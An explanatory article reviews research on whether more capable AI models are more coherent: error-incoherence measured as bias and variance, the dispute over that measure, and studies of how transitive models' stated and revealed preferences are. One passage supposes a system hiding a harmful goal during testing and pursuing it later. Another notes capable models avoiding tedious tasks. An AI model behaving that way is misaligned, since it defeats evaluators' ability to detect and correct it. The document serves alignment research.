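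These rankings are the opinions of a few scientists, not measurements of how the creatures or machines behaved. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to judge how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself. A person with many interests might be hard to describe with a single utility function and still rarely undermine themselves.

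Raters may also have mistaken simplicity for coherence. One LessWrong contributor imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree doesn't pull the lever even when it needs water, so it isn't pursuing water effectively, but it seems coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe. Sohl-Dickstein similarly acknowledges that people may see incoherence in a clever animal only because they don't understand what it is doing.

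The choice of examples could have created part of the pattern. Suppose institutions become well known if they are either very clever or very single-minded. The less clever institutions on a list of well-known ones will then mostly be single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated among institutions in general. This explanation works less well for animals, which don't need either quality to be listed.

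Less coherent systems can still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80 to 40 percent, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore thinks it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings than how coherent it is. For example, people are less single-minded than amoebas but kill them through routine cleaning.

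### Bias and variance in AI errors

Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues later measured the behaviour of AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a model writes a piece of software 30 times, and a single test checks each attempt.

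| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

With one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises as a model improves from never passing to usually passing. With many tests, it depends on which ones the model fails. For example, a model that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth has an error-incoherence of zero.

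Error-incoherence is therefore different from a GARP violation. Measuring it requires a correct answer, whereas a GARP test compares a person's choices only with one another. A model that reliably chose A over B, B over C and C over A would have circular preferences but no variance. Another model might have coherent preferences but give varying wrong answers about chemistry.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. In one example, when asked the same question about being disconnected repeatedly, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

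Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Telling models to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it too, though a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

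Model size had no consistent effect on the share of errors that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and variance accounted for a smaller share of their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell faster than variance as size increased in small models trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. These models seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

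### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure, error-incoherence, has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. A model that almost never errs can score close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The post also argues that small models' bias came from lack of ability, so the decline in bias as models grow reveals little about whether a superintelligent system would have harmful goals.

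In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one reader says that harder tasks naturally produce more random mistakes. The comparison of attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, because the difficulty was the same. Another reader points out that the measure could count deliberate randomizing (in rock-paper-scissors, for example) as incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications. They revised the paper to use "error-incoherence", and their blog post now describes an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and this measure. They still maintain that high variance with low bias is safer, because any unwanted goals would differ from one attempt to the next.

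That defence works only if the tests reveal the relevant bias. A system that hid a harmful goal during testing would appear to have little bias, even if it consistently pursued that goal afterwards. The experiments also needed tasks with clear right answers, so they couldn't measure a model's preferences on tasks without them.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Research on models' preferences comes closer to the experiments on people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes, which random choices would produce a quarter of the time. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1 percent in the largest. A utility function also predicted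 larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and the larger models' rankings of gambles came closer to expected utility.

These were stated preferences, since nothing happened to a model as a result of its choice. Mazeika and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent rather than as contradicting itself.

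In their data on patience, however, larger models' choices between money now and money later fit hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. More capable models thus appeared more transitive but, like Emma, less consistent over time.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, and excluding them left 14 models and a correlation of −0.60. For work tasks from different industries, the same exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. As Wang and colleagues point out, a preference for the first option is itself incoherent, but losing this habit is different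 from acquiring a more unified set of goals.

More capable models also appeared more averse to tedious tasks. When choosing between two lists to sort or convert, they more often picked the shorter one, compared with their choices between creative tasks of similar length. This could be a change in taste, but an unchanged aversion could also look stronger if their choices were less noisy.

A model that ranks outcomes coherently may not work harder for the ones it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a utility ranking to the choices of seven models, and it correctly predicted other choices 94.4 percent of the time. But when they offered the models preferred outcomes as a reward for better work, they found no reliable improvement, as Wang and colleagues report.

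*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between model size and coherence. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. The researchers compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted the cases in which a model's preference rose or stayed the same with each better version.

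| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one, with or without reasoning. Yet all three identified the better version at least 95 percent of the time when they compared two directly.

The test is strict, because one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If each step had an independent 5 percent chance of a dip, only 74 percent of sequences would pass. A model can also pass without responding to the differences at all, because the test only penalizes dips. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, 80.1 percent, and whose average preferences barely changed as the versions improved.

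Turning reasoning on is the closest AI counterpart to the memory-load experiment in Athens, because it changes how much reasoning a model does without retraining it. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, coherence rose in five of them and fell in the sixth, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.
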